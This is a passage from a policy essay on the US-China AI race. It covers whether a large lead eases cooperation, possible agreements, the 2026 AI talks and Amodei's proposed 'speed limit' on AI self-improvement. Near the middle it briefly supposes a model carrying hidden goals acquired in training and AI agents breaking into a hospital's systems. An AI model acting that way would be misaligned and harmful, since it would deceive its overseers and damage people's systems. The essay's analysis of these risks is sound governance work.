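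Amodei's evidence is mostly about recruits, who know the field well. Ordinary customers reward safety they can see. A bank will drop a model that sends money to the wrong account, but has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Customers also find some failures hard to see, as hospitals did when a sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases. So b is probably high for everyday reliability and close to zero for catastrophic misuse.

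Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm to strangers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that complied with the new law would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough, and he is right about the largest dangers, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

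### Whether a large lead helps cooperation

Some people who worry about safety still want the United States to race for the frontier, because they think a large lead makes cooperation easier. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, because that would give Washington leverage. Smith, who writes on Noahpinion and considers the Chinese Communist Party power-seeking, also thinks the party is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead.

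In ChinAI, Ding writes that he isn't convinced a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and he quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead. It says that when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. On the size of a lead, the paper's model supports Anthropic's position, since a larger lead (Δ) allows the leader to be safer.

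But the model assumes that the first AI wins everything and that getting there sooner brings no extra reward, so a leader uses its whole lead for safety. A lead also makes it easier for a real company to be cautious, but the company could instead use it to build a still better AI model or increase its profits.

Ding's other argument is stronger. He writes that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on verification built into the chips. Chips that report how much training they do can help enforce an agreement only if both countries use them. If China makes its own chips because it can't buy American ones, the United States will have to persuade it to add the same function. Ding accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

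In the model, chip controls could raise both Δ and e. Suppose they double Arlia's lead, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.4, but also convince Brevia that Arlia means to hold it back permanently, which raises e from 0.4 to 0.8. Arlia's safety level then stays at 0.5. The controls make the race safer if e rises by less than this, and more dangerous if it rises by more. Anthropic and Smith discuss Δ, while Ding is more concerned about something like e. Nobody has measured either.

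The argument about leverage also leaves out the leader's incentives. A follower that is far behind may well want a deal, but the leader then has less reason to offer one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's executives see no point in stopping while they are winning. A moderate lead may be better for reaching an agreement than a huge one, since both countries would still have something to gain.

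Events in 2026 give each side a little support. Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down, but it also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This fits Ding's prediction that chip controls undermine proposals to cooperate. But less than two weeks later, Beijing agreed to talks with Washington on AI. Controls evidently don't stop China from talking, although it may be less willing to make an agreement that requires concessions.

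### What governments could agree on

The kind of agreement that countries need depends on the prize, and so does the temptation to break it.

| Prize | Possible agreement | Who could check it | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Limits on training, or on the use of AI to develop better AI | Inspectors inside laboratories | Possibly decisive |
| Compute stock | Limits on new data centers, or chips that report their use | Inspectors, satellites and the chips themselves | Large, but it takes years |
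| Domestic adoption | Shared safety standards and reports of serious incidents | Mostly each country's own regulators | Small |
| Global distribution | Common tests for market access, and notice before cutting off customers | Customers and independent testers | Some extra sales |

A limit on frontier training is the hardest of these agreements to keep. If a few months' lead can decide the race, each country has to worry that the other is training a model in secret and that it may find out too late to respond. A limit on the size of training runs would also miss many models, since most of Anthropic's models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Inspectors would have to see what researchers were doing, which would give them access to a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

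Countries need less trust to share standards and incident reports. A hospital in Arlia is safer if it learns that a model gave patients the wrong dose in Brevia, and Brevia loses little by reporting the case. If Brevia hides its next accident, Arlia is worse informed but not in danger of defeat. Each country can therefore begin with limited cooperation and stop if the other cheats. Agreements on market access are harder, because a government can use a safety standard to exclude foreign models. But trade negotiators have a lot of experience with such disputes.

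These easier agreements do little about the gravest danger. A shared standard for medical software would not reveal hidden goals that a model acquired in training, and two countries that cooperate well on adoption could still have laboratories racing toward AI that neither country can control. An adoption race makes cooperation easier partly because the agreements address smaller problems.

### The talks of September and November 2026

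The American and Chinese governments made a modest start during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' almost identical statements. The main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where China's State Council writes "AI," as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't mean the talks are about AI far smarter than people.

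Some observers have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using it and what details each country would share. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could prevent Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the call would help only if Washington knew about the accident and was willing to admit it.

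Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions," which leaves the scope unclear. The second phrase would exclude a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

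Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition." He also called America's technological lead its best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules that same week. The two governments are therefore cooperating on how they use AI while competing over who has the best model and the most chips. The incident channel could reduce the dangers of racing to deploy, and the military understanding limits adoption by armed forces. But nothing the two governments announced would slow the race to the frontier.

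Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A useful next step would be to agree on a list of incidents that each country must report, since the channel has little value until both know when to use it.

### Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier

The most detailed recent plan for slowing frontier AI development came from Anthropic, in a September essay by Amodei that proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Then companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

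In the November essay, Amodei turns this into an outline for an American law. He wants risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on self-improvement and broader measures to pace frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a newly finished frontier model to develop better ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen the period later. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work in the meantime, and they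 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström would rather stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

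Those figures also show why Anthropic might hesitate to wait longer alone. Chinese models are mostly four to seven months behind, so Anthropic could take six 14-day delays and still be ahead of them. A delay of 12 to 18 months would erase that lead, unless Chinese companies slowed down too or depended on American models to make progress. American rivals are closer and would pass Anthropic sooner. A law that applied to every American company would solve the problem of American rivals but not Chinese ones. Amodei argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down by other means. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

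In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, so Anthropic's rivals have reason to be suspicious. The evaluators and the law would partly address this by taking some decisions away from Anthropic, but the 14-day wait is still a limit that Anthropic chose for itself.

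Amodei's proposal is mainly about the part of the frontier race in which AI builds better AI. The waiting period would not stop a hospital or a factory from using a new model on the day it is released, although other parts of the plan, such as testing, could delay the release. The Chinese government puts adoption first, so it would give up little by accepting the waiting period, which is one of the few limits on the frontier it might accept. Xiaomi and the other Chinese companies that want AI to improve itself would like it less. Washington and Beijing would also need evaluators inside each other's laboratories, or some substitute that both trusted, and neither the September nor the November announcement provided for that.
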